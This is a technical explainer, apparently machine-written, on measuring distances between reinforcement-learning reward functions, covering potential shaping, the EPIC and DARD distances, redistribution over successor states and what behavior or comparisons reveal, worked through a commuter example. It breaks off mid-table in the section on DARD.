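# Reward differences that remain after potential shaping and scale are removed

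## Rewards, behavior and the canonical form that removes shaping and scale

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent can take, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. A programmer can write this function directly for a board game, but nobody knows how to do that for most real-world tasks. Researchers therefore use machine learning to infer a reward function from data, such as human demonstrations or people's choices between two recordings of behavior.

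The usual way to evaluate an inferred reward function is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that this check is slow and doesn't distinguish a bad reward function from bad training. A reward function can also pass in the test environment but cause bad behavior in a slightly different one. They proposed measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without training an agent. Two reward functions can differ in almost every value and still lead to identical behavior, so a useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect behavior.

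### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, dynamics τ (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function.

Suppose a commuter starts at Home and wants to reach the Office, either by riding the bus or by walking. Walking always leads to the Office. Riding leads there with probability 0.8 and to a third state, Stuck in traffic, with probability 0.2. From Stuck in traffic, the commuter can keep riding or get off and walk. Both lead to the Office, where the trip ends.

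The reward R(s,a,s') is a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in the successor state s'. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving by bus, 6 for arriving on foot, and 0 for every other triple, including getting stuck. The same action can then give different rewards, as riding from Home gives a reward of 10 or 0 depending on the traffic.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

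G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected return from that state, and J(π) is the expected return from the starting states. The policy order ranks all policies by J. For the commuter, riding and staying on the bus has an expected return of 0.8·10 + 0.2·(0 + 0.9·10) = 9.8. The expected return is 9.08 for riding but getting off when stuck, and 6 for walking from the start.

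### Why plain numerical distance fails

The Euclidean (L2) distance between two reward functions, each treated as a list of numbers, does not reliably show how differently they rank policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which builds another family of reward distances, dismisses this obvious measure in a footnote. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant scales every policy's expected return by the same factor without changing the order of policies, yet the L2 distance between the original and scaled rewards can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, if a reward is scaled down almost to zero, its L2 distance from its own negative is tiny, even though the two rewards rank policies in exactly opposite orders.

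In the commuter example, the L2 distance between R and 100R is about 1,633, even though both rank every pair of policies the same way. The distance between 0.001R and −0.001R is only about 0.03, but staying on the bus is the best plan under one and the worst under the other.

Scale on its own would be easy to deal with: divide each reward by its size before comparing. Potential shaping takes more work.

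### Potential shaping

Practitioners often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a small bonus for getting nearer the goal, say. Some of these bonuses backfire, because the agent finds a way to collect them without doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot backfire. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace R by

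R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains potential on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a trajectory of T steps the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the process runs forever and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's J, the average potential of the starting states, and the order of the policies doesn't change. This argument doesn't use the dynamics, so the optimal policies are the same with and without shaping whatever the dynamics are, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes.

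Conversely, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions differ by potential shaping if their returns differ by the same constant on all trajectories from a given state.

If the commuter's Home has a potential of 2, Stuck 5 and the Office 0, the reward for a smooth bus ride drops from 10 to 8, and the reward for getting stuck rises from 0 to 2.5. The three plans are then worth 7.8, 7.08 and 4, each exactly 2 less than before.

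The potential at the Office had to be zero. When a trajectory ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return, and a policy can change it by arriving sooner or later. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires Φ = 0 in every terminal state. In its formalism, a terminal state loops onto itself with zero reward, and a nonzero potential there would add (γ − 1)Φ to the reward on each loop.

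*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) extends the condition to the state in which a training run stops because it has hit its step limit. The paper also draws the consequence that adding a constant c to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. In an endless process the constant is harmless, because adding it is the same as shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) everywhere. If 30 is subtracted from each of the commuter's rewards up to arrival, walking, which always takes one step, is worth −24. Riding sometimes takes two steps, in which case 30 is subtracted twice, so its value falls to −25.6 and walking becomes the best plan.

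Apart from these endings, potential shaping and positive scaling leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Ng and colleagues proved that no other change to the reward is guaranteed to do this without further assumptions about the environment.

### The EPIC distance, step by step

Gleave and colleagues built a distance between reward functions, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that ignores potential shaping and scale. EPIC first replaces each reward function with a canonical form, which is the same for all its shaped versions, and then correlates the two canonical forms.

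For the canonical form, pick a distribution over states and a distribution over actions, for instance uniform ones. Draw S and S' independently from the first and A from the second. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

The expression is easier to read with a shorthand. Write m(s) for the average reward on leaving s, when both the action and the successor are random draws, and m̄ for the average of m over all states. Then

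C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

So the canonical form is itself a shaped version of R, with m as the potential and a constant taken off at the end.

Shaping R with a potential Φ, whose average is Φ̄, gives a new reward R' and changes the average reward on leaving s from m(s) to m(s) + γΦ̄ − Φ(s). In the formula, the −Φ(s) added to the reward cancels with the +Φ(s) from subtracting the new m(s), and the added γΦ(s') cancels with the −γΦ(s') in the new γm(s'). The last term of the formula removes the remaining multiples of Φ̄. This last cancellation requires S and S' to have the same distribution, so that the average potential is the same at both ends of a random transition. The result is C(R') = C(R) for any Φ.

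With uniform distributions over the commuter's three states and two actions, m is 2.67 at Home and at Stuck and 0 at the Office, and m̄ is 1.78. The original reward and the version shaped with potentials 2, 5 and 0 then give the same canonical numbers:

| Transition | R | Shaped R' | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, ride, Office | 10 | 8 | 5.73 |
| Home, ride, Stuck | 0 | 2.5 | −1.87 |
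| Home, walk, Office | 6 | 4 | 1.73 |
| Stuck, ride, Office | 10 | 5 | 5.73 |
| Stuck, walk, Office | 6 | 1 | 1.73 |

This calculation does not use the dynamics τ. Because S' is a random draw that does not depend on where the action leads, the averages include triples that never occur, such as walking from the Office and arriving at Home. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that is impossible where the reward was learned may be possible where someone later uses it, and they wanted the distance to apply in both environments.

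The second stage takes care of scale. Draw transitions from a coverage distribution, which says how much each transition counts, and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on those transitions. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 when the canonical rewards correlate perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. The canonical form of 100R is 100 times the canonical form of R, and a correlation takes no notice of a positive factor, so R and 100R are at distance 0. The pair 0.001R and −0.001R, which the L2 distance put almost on top of each other, is at distance 1. (A reward made of nothing but shaping has a canonical form of zero everywhere, and for it the correlation is undefined.)

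Skalse and colleagues prove in *STARC* that EPIC equals half the L2 distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to length one. This requires the coverage distribution to match the distributions used to compute the canonical form, because otherwise the canonical rewards may not average zero. Gleave and colleagues allow them to differ, and warn that a state left out of all the distributions has no effect on the distance, whatever its reward.

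EPIC is a pseudometric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance, but two different reward functions can have distance 0 between them.

### Three meanings of "same behavior"

The name EPIC speaks of equivalent policies, and the literature uses at least three notions of equivalence.

*STARC* treats two rewards as equivalent when they give the same policy order, meaning that one policy earns more than another under the first reward exactly when it does under the second. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that, in a fixed environment, two rewards give the same policy order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scale, and redistribution over successor states. Redistribution is any change to the reward that preserves, for every s and a, the average of R(s,a,s') over s',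 weighted by the transition probabilities. EPIC removes potential shaping and scale but not redistribution.

A stricter notion uses an agent that is only noisily rational. Let the advantage A*(s,a) be the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the best return available from s. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The softmax, or Boltzmann-rational, policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Economists and researchers who infer people's goals from their behavior often model people this way. Shaping lowers both parts of the advantage by Φ(s), so it leaves the policy unchanged, but rescaling the rewards changes it. At Home, walking has an advantage of −3.8, so with β = 0.5 the commuter walks about 13% of the time. Doubling all the rewards reduces this to about 2%. *A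 Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that larger rewards also make a close relative of the softmax policy less random. Skalse and colleagues showed in their *Invariance* paper that the softmax policy for a known β determines the reward, including its scale, up to shaping and redistribution.

Under the loosest notion, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies. Raising the commuter's reward for walking from Home to the Office from 6 to 9.5 preserves this set but changes the policy order. Riding and staying on the bus is still best at 9.8, but walking now ranks above getting off when stuck, which is worth 9.08.

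In a given environment, two rewards with the same softmax policy have the same policy order, and two with the same policy order have the same optimal policies. Neither converse holds. Preserving the optimal policies would be enough if agents reliably found one, but learning algorithms often don't, so Skalse and his co-authors suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy order. For example, an agent that learns the second-best policy will behave differently under the commuter's two rewards.

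EPIC belongs with the policy order, since it throws scale away. Suppose the coverage distribution gives every transition some probability and the distance between two rewards is 0. Their canonical forms then match up to a positive factor, the rewards themselves differ only by shaping and scale, and they put all policies in the same order under any dynamics. A distance of 0 is thus sufficient for the same policy order. (For the same softmax policy it is not, unless the scales also happen to agree.)

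Two rewards can order all policies identically in every environment with the same states and actions, even when no shaping or scaling turns one into the other. *STARC* gives an example with two states and two actions. Both rewards are zero except when the agent takes the first action in the first state. The first reward is then 1 if the agent stays in that state and a small amount, say 0.1, if it moves to the other, and the second reward swaps these two values. Whatever the dynamics, a policy's expected return under either reward is a positive multiple of the expected discounted number of times it takes that action in that state, so the two rewards order all policies identically. Yet with uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, their EPIC distance is about 0.70, nearly that of two uncorrelated rewards.

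## Moving reward between possible successor states

The commuter can decide whether to ride the bus but not whether it gets stuck. Riding from Home earns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 8. Suppose the reward for arriving falls to 7.5 and the reward for getting stuck rises to 10. The average is still 0.8·7.5 + 0.2·10 = 8. Riding and staying on the bus is worth 0.8·7.5 + 0.2·(10 + 0.9·10) = 9.8, riding but getting off when stuck is worth 9.08, and walking is worth 6, all the same as before.

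This is redistribution over successor states, which EPIC leaves in. Skalse and colleagues, who call it S'-redistribution in their *Invariance* paper, write the condition for two rewards R₁ and R₂ as

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')] for every s and a,

where the successor S' follows the dynamics τ. Reward can move between any successors that the same state and action can lead to, at an exchange rate set by their probabilities. The bus is four times as likely to arrive as to get stuck, so taking 2.5 off the reward for arriving pays for adding 10 to the reward for getting stuck. (A transition with probability zero has no weight in the average, so its reward can take any value.)

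Unlike potential shaping, redistribution depends on the dynamics. If the bus got stuck half the time, the immediate reward for riding would average 5 under the old numbers and 8.75 under the new ones.

### Why every Q-function stays the same

The Q-function of a policy π, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

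Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γQ(S',A')].

Here S' follows the dynamics and A' follows the policy. The reward enters only through its average over S', as a rearrangement makes plain:

E[R(s,a,S')] = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(S',A')].

So the Q-function determines the average reward for every s and a. These averages also determine the Q-function, because the Bellman equation has only one solution. If it had two, their difference D would satisfy D(s,a) = γE[D(S',A')]. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the largest absolute value of D would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, D must be zero everywhere.

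Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every policy, including the optimal ones, two rewards have the same Q-function if and only if they differ by redistribution. Redistribution also leaves unchanged anything that depends on the reward only through a Q-function: the value of each state, the expected return J, the advantages, the optimal policies and the softmax policy.

The redistribution can change the returns of single trajectories. Under the original reward, a smooth bus trip returns 10 and a trip that gets stuck and continues by bus returns 9. After the redistribution, they return 7.5 and 19. This change doesn't matter to an agent that maximizes expected return, but it might matter to a commuter who dislikes risk.

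The change would also affect how a person compares recordings of the two trips. Researchers often model the probability that the person chooses recording 1 over recording 2 as 1/(1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. With β = 0.5, the person prefers the smooth trip about 62% of the time under the original reward and about 0.3% of the time under the redistributed one, even though the two rewards rank all policies identically.

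Skalse and colleagues show that an observer with unlimited comparisons of this kind, between pieces of trajectories of any length, can recover the reward of every possible transition. The observer compares a single transition with an empty recording, whose return is zero, and calculates the reward from the odds. Redistribution therefore doesn't affect the choice of policy, but it does affect predictions of how people will compare recordings.

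### What the policy order determines

Skalse and Abate prove their theorem about the policy order for environments where every state is reachable. A geometric picture from *STARC* helps to explain why the order determines the reward function up to shaping, redistribution and positive scale.

Each policy has a discounted visit count for every transition (s,a,s'), which is the average number of times it passes through that transition, with later visits discounted. The expected return J is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward of its transition, so J is a linear function of the counts. With n states and k actions, the counts of all possible policies form a polytope (a solid with flat faces), which has n(k − 1) dimensions according to Skalse and colleagues. A policy has the same number of free parameters, since the k action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

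If two linear functions rank all points of such a solid in the same order and are not constant on it, they differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. So if R₁ and R₂ rank policies in the same order, then for some positive number c, the leftover reward R₂ − cR₁ gives every policy the same J.

It remains to find out what such a leftover reward can look like. Take a policy that visits every state. If one action in some state had a higher Q-value than another, shifting probability towards it would raise J. But J is the same for all policies, so every action in a state must have the same Q-value, which is then the value V(s) of the state. The Bellman equation gives

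E[R(s,a,S')] = V(s) − γE[V(S')].

This is the average of a shaping term with potential Φ = −V. The rest of the leftover reward averages to zero for every s and a, so it is redistribution.

### What the softmax policy determines

A softmax policy with a known β determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The proof recovers the advantages from the policy, then the reward from the advantages. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, so any action's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the best action's probability, divided by β. At Home with β = 0.5, the commuter walks 13% of the time and rides 87% of the time, so the recovered advantage of walking is log(0.13/0.87)/0.5 ≈ −3.8.

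Suppose two rewards have the same advantages. Their optimal Q-functions can then differ only by an amount that depends only on the state. Shaping the first reward with that amount as the potential makes the Q-functions equal, and by the Bellman argument the two rewards then differ only by redistribution. Skalse and colleagues obtain the same result for the maximum causal entropy policy, which is related to the softmax policy but also accounts for its own future randomness.

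Doubling the commuter's rewards changed the softmax policy, but the EPIC distance between the original and doubled rewards is 0. Removing scale therefore discards information needed to predict how often the commuter makes a mistake.

How much EPIC loses by removing scale depends on whether β is known. The policy depends only on the product of β and the advantage, so doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. An observer who assumes β = 1 when it is really 0.5 will infer rewards half as large as the true ones, which still rank policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax model tolerates a wrong β in this sense, but no other error about how the policy depends on the reward. If β is unknown, the scale of the inferred reward means little and EPIC loses nothing by removing it.

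Redistribution causes the opposite problem, because EPIC keeps a difference that the behavior doesn't reveal. Suppose a program infers a reward from unlimited demonstrations by a softmax agent, and this reward explains the agent's behavior perfectly. It can still differ from the true reward by any redistribution over successors, and the program's inductive bias determines which one. EPIC can therefore report a large distance even though the program has learned everything the demonstrations contain.

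### A two-state example

The arithmetic for the two-state pair of rewards from *STARC* shows how redistribution makes the EPIC distance between them large. The states are s₁ and s₂, and the actions are a₁ and a₂. From either state, a₁ leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability one half each, and a₂ always leads to s₂. R₁ is 1 when the agent takes a₁ in s₁ and stays there, and 0.1 when it takes a₁ in s₁ and moves to s₂. R₂ swaps these two values, and both rewards are zero for all other transitions.

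Taking a₁ in s₁ earns (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 on average under both rewards, so they differ by redistribution and each policy has the same Q-function under both. For example, with γ = 0.9, the policy that always takes a₁ has value 3.025 from s₁ and 2.475 from s₂ under either reward.

For the EPIC distance, use uniform distributions over states and actions. The average reward on leaving s₁ is m(s₁) = (1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.275 for both rewards. On leaving s₂ it is 0, and the overall average m̄ is 0.1375. The canonical form adds γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄ to each reward, which for staying in s₁ comes to 0.2475 − 0.275 − 0.12375 = −0.15125. The same calculation for the other transitions gives these values:

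| Transition | R₁ | R₂ | Canonical R₁ | Canonical R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁, s₁ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.849 | −0.051 |
| s₁, a₁, s₂ | 0.1 | 1 | −0.299 | 0.601 |
| s₁, a₂, s₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.151 | −0.151 |
| s₁, a₂, s₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.399 | −0.399 |
| s₂, either action, s₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| s₂, either action, s₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.124 | −0.124 |

Each of the last two rows stands for two transitions, so there are eight in all, and both canonical columns average zero over the eight. The correlation is then the sum of the products of the two columns, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. The two transitions with swapped rewards contribute −0.223 to the sum of products, and the other six contribute 0.243, which leaves 0.020. The sums of squares are 1.053 and 0.607. Therefore

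ρ = 0.020/√(1.053·0.607) ≈ 0.025

D = √((1 − 0.025)/2) ≈ 0.70.

R₁ and R₂ have the same m, so EPIC adds the same numbers to both when it computes their canonical forms, and the gap of 0.9 on each of the two swapped transitions does not change.

A distance that does not use the dynamics cannot ignore redistribution in every environment unless it is zero between all rewards. Take any two rewards R and R*, and two environments whose transition probabilities differ for every state and action. For each s and a, we can choose values R°(s,a,s') that have the same average as R in the first environment and the same average as R* in the second. This means solving two linear equations, which always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. If the distance ignored redistribution in both environments, R° would be at distance 0 from both R and R*,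 so by the triangle inequality R and R* would be at distance 0 from each other. Removing redistribution therefore requires choosing dynamics to average over, which Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to avoid.

### How many harmless dimensions remain

A reward on n states and k actions is a list of n²k numbers, one for each triple (s,a,s'). Redistribution can change these numbers in any way that preserves the average for each of the nk state-action pairs, so it accounts for n²k − nk dimensions. Shaping accounts for another n, because the potential of each state can be chosen freely.

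These two sets of changes do not overlap. A shaping term that was also a redistribution would average zero for every s and a, so its potential would satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S')]. The argument that ruled out a second solution of the Bellman equation shows that Φ is then zero everywhere. Subtracting both kinds of change from the total leaves n²k − (n²k − nk) − n = n(k − 1) dimensions, the same number as the polytope of policies has. (The count leaves out terminal states, where the potential has to be zero.)

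Skalse and colleagues tested reward distances in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, where a reward function consists of 32·32·4 = 4,096 numbers. Shaping accounts for 32 of these dimensions, and another 96 affect the ordering of policies. The remaining 3,968 only redistribute reward among successor states, though some of them belong to transitions that cannot occur. EPIC removes none of these 3,968, so it keeps about 41 redistribution dimensions for every dimension that affects the policy ordering. Removing scale hardly changes the count, since it only removes the reward's overall size.

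The number of dimensions does not determine how far apart two particular rewards are along them. A learned reward might happen to split reward among successors the same way the true reward does, especially if both depend little on the successor. But neither the policy order nor a softmax agent's behavior gives a learning program evidence about the correct split.

### Rewards that depend only on state and action

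Many researchers use rewards r(s,a) that do not depend on the successor. An appendix to the *Invariance* paper by Skalse and colleagues argues that redistribution vanishes in this case, because the reward cannot vary between successors, and concludes that the Q-function then determines the reward uniquely. This is correct, since the Bellman equation recovers the expected reward from the Q-function, and E[r(s,a)] is r(s,a).

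It is tempting to infer that EPIC would then have only shaping and scale to remove. Skalse and Abate point out the catch, which is that shaping and redistribution can each lead out of the set of state-action rewards while the two together lead back into it. Shape r with any potential Φ. The result, r(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), usually depends on the successor. Then use redistribution to replace it by its average:

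r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s).

This is a state-action reward again. Neither step changed the policy order under τ, so r and r' rank all policies identically there.

In the two-state environment, let r pay 0.55 for taking a₁ in s₁ and nothing otherwise, and choose the potentials Φ(s₁) = 1 and Φ(s₂) = 0. The expected potential of the next state is 0.5 after a₁ and 0 after a₂, which gives

| State and action | r | r' |
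|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁ | 0.55 | 0 |
| s₁, a₂ | 0 | −1 |
| s₂, a₁ | 0 | 0.45 |
| s₂, a₂ | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always takes a₁ has a value of 3.025 from s₁ under r and 2.025 under r', a drop equal to the potential of s₁. From s₂, where the potential is zero, its value is 2.475 under both. Neither reward depends on the successor, and both rank every policy the same way. But with the same uniform distributions as before, their canonical forms have a correlation of 0.24, which gives a large EPIC distance of about 0.62.

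EPIC can cancel an ordinary shaping term because γΦ(s') varies with the successor and the canonical form contains a matching term, γm(s'). Averaging turns γΦ(s') into γE[Φ(S')], which varies with the state and action instead. To see when EPIC can still cancel the change, write h(s,a) for the amount added to r and apply the canonical form to h alone:

h(s,a) − m(s) + γ(m(s') − m̄),

where m(s) is now the average of h over actions in state s. For this to be zero everywhere, h must be the same for all actions in a state, and its average m must be the same for all states. So h is a constant, which requires Φ to be constant too. For any other potential, EPIC gives r and r' a positive distance, provided that r doesn't rank all policies equally. This holds for deterministic dynamics as well, because EPIC draws the successor at random even where the action determines it.

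State-action rewards do make the problem much smaller. With 32 states and 4 actions, the dimensions divide as follows:

| Dimensions | Rewards on (s,a,s') | Rewards on (s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| Matter to the policy order | 96 | 96 |
| Harmless, and EPIC removes them | 32 | 1 |
| Harmless, and EPIC leaves them in | 3,968 | 31 |
| Total | 4,096 | 128 |

The single dimension that EPIC removes from state-action rewards is the addition of a constant.

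Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, arrived at the same freedom by studying what an agent's behavior reveals. Their agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Its policy satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[v(S')] − v(s),

where v(s) is the best value the agent can get from state s, with the entropy bonus included. Solving for the reward gives

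r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')].

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, λ and γ still can't rule out any function v as the value function. Cao and colleagues prove that, for every v, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy and has v as its value function. Replacing one v with another changes the reward by γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), where Φ is the old v minus the new one. This change is again shaping followed by averaging.

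Their count of free numbers also agrees. The reward has nk numbers and the policy reveals n(k − 1) of them, which leaves n free, or 32 of the 128 in the example.

Each choice of the free numbers v gives a different explanation of the same behavior. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), and the agent chooses each action for its immediate reward alone. With another v, the agent chooses some of the same actions because of where they lead. Cao and colleagues say the ambiguity arises because the policy reflects both immediate reward and the value of future states without separating them.

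They also remark that, in a fixed environment, letting the reward depend on the successor adds no generality, because the reward can be replaced by its average over successors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counters that rewards on (s,a,s') have additional structure that the state-action analysis misses. Both are right, since the average under τ is enough to determine the policy order under τ, but a different environment would give a different average.

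Even in a fixed environment, the terms that redistribution adds average out only over many transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) found a practical consequence of this in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which compares two ways to infer a state-action reward from demonstrations. Maximum likelihood selects the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. The min-max method selects the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best policy, with a bonus for randomness as in the work of Cao and colleagues. The two methods are equivalent with unlimited data, and also with limited data if the starting state and the dynamics are deterministic.

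If the dynamics are random, the two objectives differ by terms of the form V(s') − E[V(S')], the value of the state that followed minus the average over those that could have followed. Like a redistribution, each term averages zero for every state and action, but in a small set of demonstrations the average can be positive. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these terms also make the maximum likelihood problem nonconvex in general, so a search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, while the min-max problem stays convex.

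## Reward on transitions that never occur

Walking from Home always takes the commuter to the Office, never into traffic. A reward function still assigns a value to the triple (Home, walk, Stuck), but changing it from 0 to 1,000 makes no difference to any policy. This is an extreme case of redistribution over successor states. Because the triple has probability zero, no other reward has to change to make up for it.

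Unreachable states allow a separate kind of change to the reward. Suppose the town also has an Airport, from which a person can ride to the Office for a reward of 10 or walk there for 6, but no route leads from Home to the Airport. The transitions from the Airport are still possible, since the dynamics give them positive probability. Lowering the reward for riding from 10 to 0 changes the average reward for that state and action, so it isn't redistribution. It changes the Q-function at the Airport but not the expected return from Home, so the policy order stays the same.

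A softmax policy gives action probabilities for every state, including the Airport. With β = 0.5, the probability of riding from there is 0.88 before the change and 0.05 after it. Someone who knows the whole policy would notice this change, but someone who only watches the commuter's trips would not. The theorem about the policy order assumed that every state is reachable. *STARC* makes the same assumption and notes that unreachable states can be deleted. Deleting them is safe as long as they stay unreachable.

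### What trajectories reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out what an observer can learn about the reward from unlimited trajectories in their *Invariance* paper. Softmax and maximum causal entropy policies take every action with nonzero probability, so their trajectories eventually visit every reachable state and show how often the agent takes each action there. These trajectories determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and arbitrary changes to the reward on transitions that can't occur in any trajectory from a starting state.

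A softmax agent may take a very long time to reach some states. If the only way into a state is an action with an advantage of −20, an agent with β = 1 takes that action at most about once in 500 million tries.

An optimal agent reveals less because it avoids some states it could reach. Suppose the commuter can also cycle from Home to a Park for a reward of 0, then continue to the Office for a reward of 5. Cycling is worth 0.9·5 = 4.5 and riding the bus is worth 9.8, so an optimal commuter never enters the Park. An observer can't tell which action is best there, or whether continuing to the Office earns 5 or −5,000.

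The observer does know that the reward for continuing is at most 9.8/0.9 ≈ 10.9, because above that, cycling would beat the bus and would appear in the observed trips. This limit depends on the reward for entering the Park. If that reward were −90, the limit would be 110.9.

The general theorem uses a function Ψ that assigns a value to each state. A reward R' is consistent with an optimal agent's trajectories if and only if some Ψ satisfies

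E[R'(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality for exactly the actions in a set O(s). Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under R', and O(s) contains the optimal actions. In states that the agent visits, O(s) must match the agent's choices (the theorem assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions). In all other states, O(s) can be any nonempty set of actions. The inequality still applies to actions that lead out of the visited states, so if the states beyond have a high value, the reward for going there must be low enough to offset it.

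The reward in the Park is therefore hidden from the observer, but unlike the reward at the Airport, it isn't harmless. Raising the reward for continuing from 5 to 10 makes cycling worth 9, which puts it ahead of walking in the policy order. The optimal commuter's trips stay the same, but a softmax commuter with β = 0.5 would cycle on about 37% of trips instead of 6%.

People's comparisons of recordings can show how the reward is split among possible successors, which behavior cannot. But nobody can record an impossible transition, so comparisons don't reveal its reward either. The results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data are as follows:

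| Data | Split among possible successors | Impossible transitions | Transitions out of unreachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy in every state | Free | Free | Known up to shaping and redistribution |
| Trajectories of a softmax agent | Free | Free | Free |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory pieces that start anywhere | Known | Free | Known |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | Known up to shaping | Free | Free |

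In the last row, the potential must be the same for all starting states. Shaping then changes the return of every trajectory by the same amount, so comparing trajectories cannot reveal the change.

The comparisons are informative because people make mistakes, and the more often they choose the worse recording, the closer the two returns must be. A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the returns, which is not enough to rank policies when outcomes are random. Without the Park, the commuter has four possible trips: a smooth ride, a ride that gets stuck and continues by bus, a walk, and a ride that gets stuck and ends on foot. Their returns are 10, 9, 6 and 5.4. Returns of 6.2, 6.1, 6 and 0 would put the trips in the same order, but the value of riding and getting off when stuck would fall from 9.08 to 0.8·6.2 = 4.96, which is less than the 6 for walking.

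### How much EPIC depends on impossible transitions

In many environments, most transitions are impossible. A 10×10 grid with four moves has 100·4·100 = 40,000 triples (s,a,s'). Each move from each cell leads to only one cell, so at most 400 triples (1%) can occur.

EPIC can use impossible transitions both when it canonicalizes rewards and when it correlates them. With uniform distributions, the average reward m(s) on leaving a cell is taken over 400 transitions (4 actions times 100 successors), of which only 4 are possible. If the coverage distribution is also uniform, 99% of the transitions in the correlation are impossible. Suppose two rewards are made of random numbers with the same spread, identical on the 400 possible transitions across all cells and independent on the rest. Their canonical forms then have a correlation of about 0.01, so the EPIC distance is about 0.70, even though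 every policy earns the same return under both.

Taking the coverage distribution from real trajectories fixes only the second stage. The first stage still has a problem because it relies on the rewards of impossible transitions to remove shaping. Suppose a learned reward equals the true reward plus shaping on the possible transitions, but the network that computes it never learned to apply the shaping to the impossible ones. To cancel the shaping, m(s) would have to fall by the full potential Φ(s), apart from a constant. But only 4 of the 400 triples that m(s) averages include the shaping, so m(s) picks up only about 1% of Φ(s), and almost all of the shaping remains in the canonical form.

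### DARD

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argued that comparing rewards on transitions that never occur makes EPIC unreliable for learned rewards. A network learns from transitions that occurred, and its output for very different transitions can be arbitrary. Their example of such a transition is a home robot teleporting across a room. If the dynamics will stay roughly the same, EPIC's independence from them is of little use and makes the distance less accurate.

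Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps EPIC's correlation stage but uses the dynamics in the canonical form:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state that the dynamics produce from s, and S'' is one that they produce from s'. Shaping adds the following amounts to the four terms:

| Term | Transitions it uses | What shaping adds |
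|---|---|---|
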